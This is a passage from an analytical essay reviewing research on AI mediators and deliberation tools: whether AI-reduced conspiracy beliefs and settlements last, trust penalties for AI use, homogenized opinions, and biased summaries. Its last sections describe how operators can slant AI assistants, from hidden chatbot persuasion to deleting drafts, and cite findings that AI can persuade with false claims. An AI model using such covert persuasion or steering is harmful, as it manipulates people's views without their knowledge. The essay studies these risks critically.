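These figures come from the original paper, which has since needed correcting. In June 2026 its publisher, *Science*, warned readers in Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that a coding error had put extra rows in the public data and that the researchers hadn't screened participants consistently. Their corrected dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, came out in September 2026 and covers 748 people in the first study and 1,346 in the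 second. The drop in belief is still about 20%, and it still lasts two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the results in two experiments. The main finding therefore looks solid, though only the first study included follow-ups.

A later experiment found a less lasting effect. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who believed such a theory and had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue against it with some of them. Average belief in that group fell from 82.3 to 67.4, and was 70.3 about five weeks later. By those averages, 80% of the drop remained, but the researchers estimate that only 49% of the effect did.

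The gap arises mostly because belief in the control group also fell during those weeks. The study admitted only people who rated a theory as likely to be true, and some of them gave a higher rating that day than they usually would. Their ratings therefore tended to fall later, an effect called regression to the mean. Groups chosen because their members disagree will likewise tend to look less divided a month later, with or without an AI, so a follow-up of group discussions also needs a control group.

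Only 896 of the 1,224 people came back for the follow-up. If the others had all returned to their old beliefs, the share that lasted would be roughly 36% (49% of 73%). The dialogue had also improved attitudes toward Jews among people who began with an unfavourable view. When Rabb and colleagues directly compared the groups at the follow-up, they still found a difference in belief but no significant difference in these attitudes. The sample for the attitude test was small, so some of the improvement may have lasted.

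The method works on other topics too. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, found that AI fact-checking reduced belief in election fraud among 1,802 Republicans, and that tailoring the arguments to a person's values worked no better than tailoring the information. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found in another experiment that such conversations also work on people who think they are talking to a person. Both findings suggest that the effect comes mostly from the facts and depends less on who presents them. That is encouraging for disputes about facts, though many disputes are not about facts.

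### Why a lasting belief isn't a lasting agreement

In the earlier example of neighbours who want to close their street on Saturdays, suppose an AI shows the bakers good evidence that closures don't usually hurt shops, and they drop their objection. Two months later they may still believe it, but if their own takings fall for three Saturdays in a row, they have new evidence and a strong reason to want the deal cancelled. Someone who stops believing that the moon landings were fake rarely faces a test like that, because they lose nothing by changing their mind.

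People who reach an agreement with an AI's help may later hear from others who oppose it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that an AI could raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it, and that a later correction reversed the increase. So a later conversation can sometimes undo the effect of an earlier one. For example, a negotiator who softens their position during a session may go home to colleagues who spend the next week arguing for the original one.

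An agreement also depends on several people at once. If each of n people independently has a probability p of sticking to it, the chance that all of them do is

pⁿ

A group agreement can be fragile even when each person is likely to stick to it. If five neighbours are each 80% likely to keep to a deal, and they decide independently, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Real neighbours influence one another, so the true figure could be higher or lower, and some agreements survive one defection.

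People often keep agreements without having changed their minds, because they signed a contract, paid a deposit or want to stay on good terms. A defendant who settles a small claim may pay every instalment while still thinking that the other side was wrong. Researchers who surveyed only beliefs would count that settlement as a failure, although the agreement worked. To find out whether an agreement held, they have to check whether people did what they promised.

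### Checking whether people keep AI-assisted settlements

People usually keep the agreements they reach through human mediation, which sets a high standard for AI mediators. The experiments with AI mediators described earlier couldn't measure compliance, because the parties were playing roles and had no obligations afterwards. Companies may have some data on this. Walmart, for example, presumably knows how often suppliers stick to the terms they agreed with its automated negotiator.

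A court that tried to measure compliance would need to choose its denominator carefully. Suppose it sent 100 similar cases to each kind of mediator, with these invented results:

| | Human mediator | AI mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 100 | 100 |
| Settlements | 65 | 80 |
| Settlements that both sides kept | 52 | 60 |
| Share of settlements kept | 80% | 75% |

The AI did worse by the usual compliance rate, but it settled 15 more cases, which were probably harder ones, and eight more pairs of people ended up with an agreement that worked. It is fairer to compare kept settlements across all 100 cases, including those that went on to a judge. The court would need about 600 cases with each kind of mediator to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 52 and 60 kept settlements per 100 cases.

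### Would people agree to take part?

AI tools can help people reach agreement only if people are willing to use them. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a February 2025 survey of 1,850 people who roughly matched the German population. Each person read a description of six tasks in running a public deliberation, such as summarizing contributions or checking facts. Three of the tasks, chosen at random, were assigned to an AI and the other three to humans. Participants then said how interested they would be in joining the deliberation.

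Interest was 0.30 points lower when an AI did the task, a small but clear effect of about 0.15 standard deviations. People also expected the quality of the deliberation to be lower. They were especially wary of AI that summarized content or combined opinions, as the Habermas Machine does. They were about as happy with AI fact-checking as with human fact-checking, although AI is arguably less suited to it.

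The study estimated that the penalty varied widely with how much people saw benefits in AI, saw risks in it, and thought it could have human qualities such as humour. On those estimates, someone one standard deviation more favourable than average on all three would slightly prefer the AI version, by about 0.1 points. Someone equally far in the other direction would prefer the human version by about 0.7 points. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch worry that this could create a new divide in who participates. An organizer who balances an assembly by age, region and education could still end up with too few people who distrust AI, and those people might also have different views on the assembly's topic.

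The penalty may have shrunk since early 2025, because far more people have now used AI, but there seems to be no comparable newer survey. The original data give some reason to doubt that familiarity alone would remove it. Each extra point on the study's scale of experience with AI went with a penalty only 0.03 points smaller. At that rate, cancelling the penalty would take ten extra points, or about six standard deviations. But these data compare different people at one time, and the penalty could change differently as a whole society gets used to AI.

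The survey respondents were also judging AI from descriptions, without having tried it. People who have used these tools are often more positive, as the participants in the charity trial were, but they had already signed up for a study. An organizer sending out invitations has to persuade people who know only that an AI will be involved.

### When the other side suspects an AI

People may also react badly to someone else using AI. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) had 219 pairs of people discuss a policy issue by text. Some could use "smart replies", short responses that a Google system suggested. Access was assigned at random, so the researchers could estimate the effect of using the replies.

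When people used more smart replies, their partners rated them as more cooperative and felt closer to them. But when people suspected that a partner was using smart replies, they rated that partner as less cooperative and more domineering, and felt less close. These suspicions correlated only weakly with actual use (0.22), so some people were judged more harshly for messages they had written themselves.

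The second result is only a correlation, and the causation could partly run the other way. Someone who finds a partner cold may decide that a machine is writing the messages. The study measured cooperation and closeness, which are related to trust but not the same. A 2026 review, *Human 2.0?*, does report lower trust when people believe a message involved AI, especially on emotional subjects, apparently because the writer seems to have left the effort to the AI.

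This could be a serious problem in disputes, where a message often matters because of the effort behind it. The seller in the jersey dispute might value an apology much less if they decided the buyer's chatbot wrote it. Smart replies were also only a few words long, while current tools write entire messages. A useful experiment would give people the same AI-assisted apology, tell only some of them that AI helped write it, and compare how often each group settles.

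### From volunteers to people with something to lose

Participants in these experiments spoke only for themselves. A union negotiator who agrees to a pay deal usually has to sell it to members who weren't in the room and haven't seen the other side's reasons or the mediator's drafts, which may have changed the negotiator's mind. Citizens' assemblies have the same problem. In the Habermas Machine's virtual assembly, a minority in favour of easier entry for asylum seekers became a narrow majority. A government that acted on that majority could face a public that hadn't taken part and still held the earlier view.

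Higher stakes might make people work harder to agree, or make them less willing to compromise. Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe a public consultation in the United States on who should get kidney transplants. Patients, doctors and advocates argued through many rounds of feedback, and it took 20 years to reach a new formula that weighs ten variables. AI could probably have shortened some of that process, for example by summarizing thousands of comments. It is much less clear whether AI could or should have hurried patients into accepting a rule that moved them down the waiting list.

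Researchers also chose the questions, whereas parties to a real dispute often fight over the agenda first. The groups were small too, with at most five people in the Habermas Machine's case. Its designers suggest reaching larger numbers in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, and the AI would write a statement for each table, then combine the 100 statements into ten and those ten into one. Members could inspect the statements at every level. The designers say the idea still needs testing.

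Dropouts may make the results look better than they should. The charity trial lost about 15% of its groups of three because members left. If people left independently, an individual dropout rate of about 5% would be enough to lose that many groups, because 0.95³ is about 0.86. Most of them probably left for ordinary reasons such as a bad connection. But if some left because the discussion was going badly, the trial lost the groups that most needed help. In a real negotiation, a walkout is one of the most important outcomes. Dropping out may also be more common online, since Gelauff and colleagues warn that people who can join easily may be less reliable about turning up.

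Most participants were British or American and comfortable with typing their opinions. The Habermas Machine learned from 2,110 people in the UK, among whom over-65s were underrepresented. It worked about as well with the 200 people in the virtual assembly, who matched the UK population much better, but that is weak evidence of how it would work in countries where people argue differently or have more reason to fear speaking openly.

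Many people would also struggle to read the material. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes iDem, a European project that builds tools to simplify texts for migrants, older people and people with intellectual disabilities. The project judged that 92% to 96% of the sentences in a set of European Parliament and UN documents needed simplifying. An AI could simplify such texts well, and this might bring in people whom ordinary consultations exclude, but the experiments on agreement haven't shown whether it would.

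### Would newer models change the results?

Most of these trials used models well behind the best of late 2026. The Habermas Machine ran on a model from 2022, and the city trial used GPT-4o. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes about what people mean and handle more languages. They can also take in far more text at once. Tessler, Evans and colleagues note that the maximum for an LLM grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025. If a trial failed because the AI was clumsy, as may have happened when participants found its long messages distracting, a repeat with a newer model could well go better.

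Better models don't automatically help with the other obstacles. They can't give a negotiator the authority to sign, make up for the bakery's lost sales or stop a losing side from changing its mind. They might find a trade that makes these problems smaller, such as closing the street on Sundays instead. They could also increase suspicion, because as AI writing improves, people have less reason to assume that a well-phrased message came from a person.

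Models of the same generation can behave differently too. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told several leading models to argue for conspiracy theories, most complied, but GPT-5.2 almost always refused. An organization that chooses a tool based on a published trial should therefore repeat at least a small version of that trial with the model it plans to use, and do so again when the supplier replaces that model.

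By the time a long follow-up study ends, people will have stopped using the AI models it tested. Researchers therefore have reason to start follow-ups early and to record details that will be useful after the models are replaced, such as who broke an agreement, when, and what had changed for them by then.

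## Does AI-assisted agreement hide or erase differences?

An agreement can last for years and still leave out what some of the people behind it think. This is one form of homogenization, but the word covers several different losses, and a tool can cause one without the others:

| What disappears | How researchers measure it | When it does no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Variety in wording and ideas | Software turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compares the lists | The group wants standard wording, as in a contract |
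| Minority positions in a summary | People, or a model trained on their ratings, score how well the summary covers each opinion | Readers want only the main points and can look up the rest |
| Variety in people's opinions | Surveys before and after the discussion | People have heard good reasons to change their minds |

People often hold discussions to narrow their differences. If the members of a divided group move closer together because they have listened to one another, the tool has worked. It is more worrying if many groups use the same AI and all reach the same position.

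Suppose six people rate a proposed tax from 1 to 7. One group of three gives ratings of 1, 3 and 5, and the other gives 3, 5 and 7. A standard formula splits up the variety among all six:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance between the groups' averages

In this example, the variance is 2.67 within groups and 1 between them, for a total of 3.67. If each group settles on its own average, the ratings become 3, 3, 3 and 5, 5, 5. The variance within groups falls to zero, but the variance between them is still 1. If an AI instead pulls everyone to 4, the total falls to zero. A researcher who looked only within each group would see perfect agreement in both cases.

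No published study seems to measure both parts for an AI mediator. In the Habermas Machine's virtual assembly, groups moved in the same direction on some questions, but this doesn't mean they moved closer to one another.

### Do people who write with AI sound alike?

In the best-known experiment on this subject, Doshi and Hauser (*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, 2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, some for up to five, and the rest worked alone. Readers rated the five-idea group's stories 8.1% more novel than those written without AI.

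But the stories by people with access to AI ideas were more like one another. On a similarity scale from 0 to 100, the increase was 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with up to five. The stories from people without AI spanned only 8.1 points on this scale, so the increases were 10.7% and 8.9% of that range.

Later studies mostly find the same effect, but their estimates of its size differ. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, pooled earlier experiments and found that people working with AI produced less varied ideas, by 0.86 standard deviations. This is a large effect, but it is based on only six comparisons. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared ideas from people with ideas from AI alone in five datasets. The AI's ideas were less varied in all five, by 0.38 to 5.54 standard deviations. That range is so wide that the average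 is of little use for predicting what would happen in a discussion of, say, asylum policy.

Differences seem more likely to be erased when AI supplies the ideas than when it only helps express them. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026), native and non-native English speakers wrote metaphors. The metaphors became more alike when AI suggested them. When people thought of their own and AI only helped explain them, the metaphors stayed about as varied as without AI, although the explanations became more similar in style. Without AI, non-native speakers produced more varied metaphors than native speakers, but this difference was no longer detectable when AI supplied the ideas. *Reactive Writers* (2026) similarly found that people covered a narrower set of topics when they wrote with an opinionated AI assistant.

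So an organizer who wants a wide range of views should probably let people write first and offer AI help afterwards. But AI polishing can also do harm, because readers judge people by how they write. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 UK adults wrote paragraphs about political issues and then edited an AI's version until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people rated both versions without knowing which was which.

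With AI, the writers seemed more alike on 22 of the 29 attributes that readers judged. They also seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale, so AI can make people sound more alike without making them sound more moderate. The writers who had seemed least confident changed the most, gaining around 18 points. In a negotiation, those may be the people most open to compromise, and AI would make them harder for the other side to identify. Writers still preferred the AI version 63% of the time, and in a follow-up, warning them about the distortions made no reliable difference.

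Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found what looks like the opposite. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Those who relied heavily on an LLM were 68.9% more likely to stay neutral than those with no access to one. The two results may not conflict, because Röttger and colleagues always gave the AI the writer's position or argument, whereas participants in the essay experiment could ask for a text before deciding what they thought. Participants also chose how heavily to use the LLM, so those without a firm view may have used it more.

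In a second test, Abdulhai and colleagues had LLMs edit student essays about self-driving cars. One student had argued that the perks did not outweigh the cons. An Anthropic model, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the point. If people edit their opinions with a chatbot before submitting them to an AI mediator, the chatbot could introduce a mistake like this before the mediation starts.

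Better design can reduce the problem. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), an analysis of 6,875 essays, found that AI made some features of the essays more alike and others more varied, and that a more specific prompt could turn one effect into the other. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated the story experiment with ideas from a range of AI personas, and similarity did not rise. The sample was only 97 stories, but a rough calculation puts the effect of one idea on similarity between −1.5 and +0.5 points, which excludes the 0.87-point increase found in the original experiment.

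### Do AI summaries leave out minority views?

If a summary written for a minister leaves out a person's argument, that person loses more than their distinctive style. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) provides the most direct evidence on how well AI summaries represent people's opinions. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions, and had five LLMs summarize them. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and rated how well a summary represented it. The researchers trained a small model on these ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 LLMs.

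To study minority views, the researchers gathered 1,000 more opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Every LLM's summaries represented the people who said yes less well than the rest. On tariffs, the gap was as large as 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, or roughly 0.6 points on the human raters' five-point scale. On an open question about how AI changes people's lives, it was about 0.02. When the researchers split opinions at random into groups of unequal size, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002.

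They also used software to identify minority opinions by their unusual content, rather than by how people saw themselves. One example was the argument that tariffs help to restart conversations about race. These opinions scored lower too, by 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. But the overlap between the people picked out by the two methods was below 10%. Many of those who felt they were in a minority held fairly common views and expressed them hesitantly. An organizer who checks a summary only for rare arguments would miss these people.

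The trained model's scores correlated only 0.48 with human ratings, so the exact gaps are uncertain. People could also reasonably disagree about how large a gap is unfair, since a short summary of 1,000 opinions has to leave things out. And the study compared LLMs only with one another, so it doesn't show whether a civil servant would do better.

Evidence from the UK government is more reassuring about that comparison. Its Incubator for AI built Consult, a tool that sorts responses to public consultations by theme. In the team's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to questions about disability benefits and employment support, and the tool's sorting matched the reviewers' more closely than the reviewers matched one another. Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* describes a second test, on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, in which the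 tool's errors hardly affected the ranking of themes.

However, a ranking mostly reflects the common themes. Suppose 10 of 1,000 responses mention a rare side effect of a procedure, and the AI misses all 10. The AI has still sorted 99% of responses correctly for that theme, and the top of the ranking is unchanged, but the minister never hears about the side effect. Officials who evaluate such a tool should report its errors on rare themes separately.

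One simple remedy is to change the prompt. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, found that LLMs summarized opinions more fairly when the prompt encouraged reasoning in frequencies (such as 30 people out of 100) instead of abstract probabilities. Larger models improved the most. Another remedy is to let people object to a draft. With the Habermas Machine, this raised the minority's weight slightly above its share of the group.

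Using AI to speak for a minority is riskier, because hiding who holds an unpopular view may protect that person but can also make the view easier to ignore. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 24 groups in South Korea, each with three "seniors" in the majority and one dissenting "junior". In some groups, an AI presented the junior's views as its own. These juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied, because the seniors discounted what they took to be a machine's opinion. In other groups, the AI raised its own counterarguments, and the juniors felt less isolated.

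### Can both sides sign because the words are vague?

A text can also appear to include everyone's view when it doesn't. Suppose an AI mediator offers the five neighbours a new statement: "Our street will close to cars on Saturdays, except for essential business access." All five sign. The three supporters think the exception is for flour deliveries, but the bakers think it includes customers, since a bakery can't do business without them. When a customer drives up on the first Saturday to collect a wedding cake, the neighbours discover that they never agreed on who could drive in.

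Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, propose a way to catch this. They ask people with different interests whether a text would allow each of several concrete cases. If p is the share who say yes, then

disagreement = 4 × p × (1 − p)

The result is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if they split evenly. The neighbours might answer like this:

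| Case | Neighbours who say the text allows it | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| An ambulance | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| A flour delivery | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| A customer collecting a wedding cake | 2 of 5 | 0.96 |
| A customer buying a loaf | 1 of 5 | 0.64 |

The average, 0.40, is the text's ambiguity score. The full method also involves checking whether the text forbids each case, because some texts neither allow nor forbid a case. A clearer version that allowed only emergency vehicles and deliveries before 9 a.m. would score close to 0, but the bakers might refuse to sign it.

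Vaguer statements did not win over opponents in the Habermas Machine's virtual assembly, although researchers had expected vagueness to increase agreement. They scored 612 winning statements for vagueness, using LLMs to invent the cases and to play 30 stakeholders for each question. In groups whose members had started out on opposite sides, fewer people strongly agreed with the vaguer statements and more slightly agreed or were neutral, but the share who disagreed hardly changed. In four Polis consultations, from Taiwan and Austria, vaguer comments were also no better at bridging differences.

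These results weaken the suspicion that the Habermas Machine succeeds by being vague, but don't rule it out. The scores only compare statements about the same question, so they can't show whether the AI's statements are vaguer overall than the ones people write. The analysis also included only statements that had won their group's vote, so the vaguest drafts may already have been eliminated.

The simulated stakeholders are also a weak point. In the one test that compared them with real people, on rules about speech at universities, their scores correlated at 0.48 with the real people's scores. For the question about British prisons, the LLM invented a stakeholder who was a homeowner in Michigan.

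Vagueness may still help negotiators who know what they are postponing, as the Libyan parties did. Dong and colleagues, who studied only public deliberation, accept this possibility. But vagueness can be dangerous when the public has to vote on the text. In 1995, Quebec came within about a percentage point of voting for sovereignty, on a question that left real doubt about what a "Yes" would authorize. Canada later passed a law that lets the House of Commons judge whether such a question is clear enough before a referendum.

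A group could protect itself by having each member privately apply the draft to a few awkward cases before anyone signs. Asking a chatbot whether the draft is vague is a poor substitute. When Dong and colleagues wrote some policies that sounded clear but would divide people, and others that sounded vague but would not, LLMs ranked them in almost exactly the wrong order.

### Publishing several statements instead of one

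An organizer who doesn't want a vague compromise could publish several clear statements. *Generative Social Choice* (2023), by Sara Fish and colleagues, uses an LLM to write statements and predict how people would rate them, and a rule to choose a small set.

The rule extends balanced justified representation from approval votes to ratings. As before, each of the k statements is matched to about n/k of the n people. The match is unfair if a group of at least n/k people would all give some other statement a certain rating or higher, and each rates the statement matched to them below that rating. A set of statements passes if the organizer can find a match with no such group.

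Suppose four statements about transport are to represent 100 residents, 25 per statement. Fifty residents care about buses, 25 about parking and 25 about cycling. Each resident rates any statement on their own topic 6 out of 7 and any other statement 2.

If all four statements are about buses, the organizer has to match the cyclists to statements they rate 2. That set fails because all 25 cyclists would rate a cycling statement 6, and a group of 25 is just large enough to count. A set with two statements on buses, one on parking and one on cycling would pass.

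The guarantee covers every statement that anyone could write, not just those that participants submitted. That makes it stronger than a rule for picking comments from a list, but it depends on the LLM. The cyclists may go unrepresented without anybody noticing if the LLM can't write a statement they like or mispredicts their ratings.

The number of statements also matters. If there were 24 cyclists instead of 25, the rule would guarantee them nothing, but with five statements the threshold would drop to 20 and they would qualify again. Whoever sets k therefore decides how large a minority must be to qualify. Hafid and colleagues point out that a balanced set can still be repetitive, so the two bus statements might be nearly identical.

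Several statements can also mislead readers about how many people hold each view. If 90 residents want a bridge and 10 don't, printing one statement for each side makes the town look evenly split. The 2025 follow-up, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, counts each statement's length against a total limit and gives each opinion space in proportion to the number of people who hold it. In a 200-word report, the supporters would get about 180 words and the opponents 20. Twenty words leave little room for an argument, but readers would know that the opponents exist and roughly how many there are.

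### Reporting that people did not agree

Sometimes the useful result is that no agreement exists. Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *KITA AI*, describe a system for policymakers that treats this as a finding to explain. It works in three steps:

1. An LLM proposes a list of people whom a policy would affect, each with a set of values, and an AI agent plays each one.
2. The agents debate proposals. An objection has to quote the argument it attacks, and it succeeds if nobody answers it.
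3. The system reports each position and the reasons for it, and judges the proposals by several standards, such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

If KITA AI's agents don't agree, its report explains where they differ, an option the Habermas Machine lacks. But all of KITA AI's stakeholders are simulated, and its developers report no trial with real ones.

Simulated stakeholders may leave out points that real ones would raise. *DOCKET* (2026) compared AI-written comments on proposed US regulations with comments from the public. About 60% of the claims in the AI's comments were procedural, compared with 16% in the public's, and only 0.8% of the AI's claims were based on experience. Dong and Yakura gave LLMs the backgrounds of their real participants, but the best model's metaphors were still only 75% as varied as those people wrote without AI.

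The disagreements may be artificial too. Shao's simulated groups agreed too easily on a logic puzzle, but in a replay of a Japanese classroom discussion about AI in hiring, the agents held to their opinions more firmly than the students had. That comparison covered only five groups. Still, a minister who reads that simulated farmers and miners can't agree should consult real farmers and miners before giving up on an agreement. KITA AI's own developers say its results are not a consultation with the population.

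It may be safer to start with real people and use AI to suggest who is missing. *The Empty Chair* (2025) tested this in a 19-person student assembly, where AI personas raised absent perspectives. The personas were useful but sometimes too general. For example, a generic tenant persona could prompt a group of homeowners to consider tenants, but it couldn't tell them what tenants in their town would accept.

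### When a decision needs one text

Many decisions need a single answer, though several statements can inform them. The neighbours' street is either open or closed at noon on Saturday. A judge can't apply four versions of a law, and two governments that sign separate statements don't have a treaty. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues call their system "not a decision procedure" for policymakers. If a group only hands over a set of statements, an official who may have heard none of the discussion will choose between them. People who want to control the outcome therefore have good reason to settle on a single text themselves.

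A single text can record disagreement. Courts often publish a majority judgment together with the dissents. The neighbours could likewise adopt the clear rule by 3 votes to 2, attach the bakers' objection, and set a date to review the bakery's takings. This text would get a lower endorsement score than the vague statement that all five signed, but the bakery's customers would know where to park.

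## Can an AI tool steer a group or be gamed?

The neighbours' text records who disagreed, but not whether the process that produced it was biased. The AI might favour car-free streets because of its training, without anyone intending it. The council that runs the tool might want the closure and have told the AI to argue for it. Or a neighbour might have exaggerated to get a better result. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. Even if the council is honest, a neighbour can still exaggerate, and honest neighbours can't correct a bias they don't notice.

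Bargaining assistants that openly work for one side are a different problem, because nobody expects them to be neutral.

### Slant that nobody intended

An LLM can shift the opinion a text expresses even when told to preserve it. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine LLMs write or improve social media posts on contested topics, using human-written texts as the starting point. They told the models to keep the original voice and meaning, and scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after. Models from all five families shifted texts in a consistent direction on most topics, for instance toward gun control and against atheism.

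The opinions a model gives when asked don't reliably predict the slant of its edits. The two correlated only moderately (0.41). On atheism, the models gave favourable opinions, but their edits slanted posts against it.

A small slant could grow as people respond to one another's edited posts. In a simplified version of the researchers' model,

final shift = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × initial slant

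Here λ is the weight people keep giving to their original opinion, and m is how much of an opinion survives the AI's edit. If λ is 0.2 and m is 0.9, an initial slant of 2 points on a 100-point scale becomes a shift of nearly 6 points. If people are more stubborn, with λ at 0.6, the shift is just over 1 point. These figures describe a network where an AI edits everything and people keep responding until average opinion settles. A mediation with two or three rounds would give a slant much less time to grow.

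AI summaries can also be politically slanted. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) tested five LLMs on debates in the European Parliament and found that their summaries represented left-of-centre parties better than others. The difference came mostly from omissions rather than misstatements, so checking each sentence for accuracy could miss the slant. The models also tended to skip speeches from the middle of a debate and represented speakers of languages other than English less faithfully.

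Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" didn't help. Summarizing each speech separately and then combining the summaries reduced the effect of speaking order, but the gaps between parties and between languages remained.

An AI mediator may also use a model to choose between drafts. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) tested four LLMs on questions without a consensus answer and found that they strongly favored their own preferred stance when acting as judges. The Habermas Machine may be less prone to this bias, because its reward model predicts what each member would prefer instead of judging which statement is better. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between the lean of its statements and the direction in which opinions moved.

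Even a careful developer has to decide what "neutral" means. Giving two sides equal space helps the smaller one, while giving them space in proportion to their numbers helps the larger one. For this reason, *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that developers should try to approximate neutrality and be realistic about the trade-offs.

### When someone tells the AI to persuade

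An operator can also slant an AI tool on purpose. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI writing assistant that argued for one side. They were twice as likely as those without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant (Waldron, 2023, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*), and their answers in a later survey also shifted toward the assistant's side.

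In two experiments with 2,582 people, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* found a similar effect from slanted autocomplete suggestions. The attitudes of people who wrote with them moved almost half a point on a five-point scale, toward the position the suggestions were slanted toward. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that attitudes shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggestions, and that about three quarters of those with AI called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference. So a council that gave residents a slanted assistant to help them write their opinions could tilt a consultation before the mediator read any of them.

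Conversation can be even more powerful. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated a UK policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win a £1,000 prize. Later, 43 of them returned after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place.

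| Persuader | Words per message | Time to reply | Rise in agreement, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | About 9.7 points |
| AI | 294 | Under 1 second | About 13 to 14 points |

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person, so its advantage seems to come mainly from how much information it can deliver. A normal AI conversation contained about 37 checkable claims, compared with about 12 when the AI was limited. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion.

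The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making false claims.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person. Professional canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity for years raised donations by about 7 pence, so the AI was more than three times as effective.

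These effects mostly faded. When the researchers recontacted people from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect.

All of these people had agreed to a long conversation about one subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead had 3,160 US voters use a custom chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.

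This moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, though a more sensitive three-question scale detected a slight shift. A single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

Part of the reason is that 40% of the users never saw a mention of basic income. But when the researchers adjusted for how many people had received an argument, the effect doubled, but only to 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. The hidden arguments were also short. In a typical conversation that mentioned basic income, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

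### What if people believe the mediator is neutral?

The group has come to discuss the topic, so a mediator doesn't have to wait for a chance to raise it. A slanted mediator would therefore probably have more influence than the 1-point result suggests. Its influence would probably still be smaller than the 21-point result, because a mediator that argued for one side at such length would look partisan.

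A mediator may also have less room to present information. The Habermas Machine's statements average 126 words, less than half the length of a typical message from the AI that beat the debaters. A live facilitator has more room if it posts long messages throughout a discussion, as the AI did in the city trial.

Velez and colleagues also ran a test closer to mediation. They paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a balanced view of it and others a favourable one. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later.

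A shift of that size can affect a group's decision more than it affects any one person. Suppose opinion on an issue follows a bell curve and splits evenly. Moving everyone by 0.168 standard deviations raises support from 50% to nearly 57%. If people then vote in random groups of five, the favoured side wins in about 62% of groups instead of 50%.

An operator could also steer a group without changing anyone's mind. If the council didn't want a Sunday closure, it could delete every draft that mentioned one. The neighbours would vote honestly on the remaining drafts, and surveys of their opinions would look normal.

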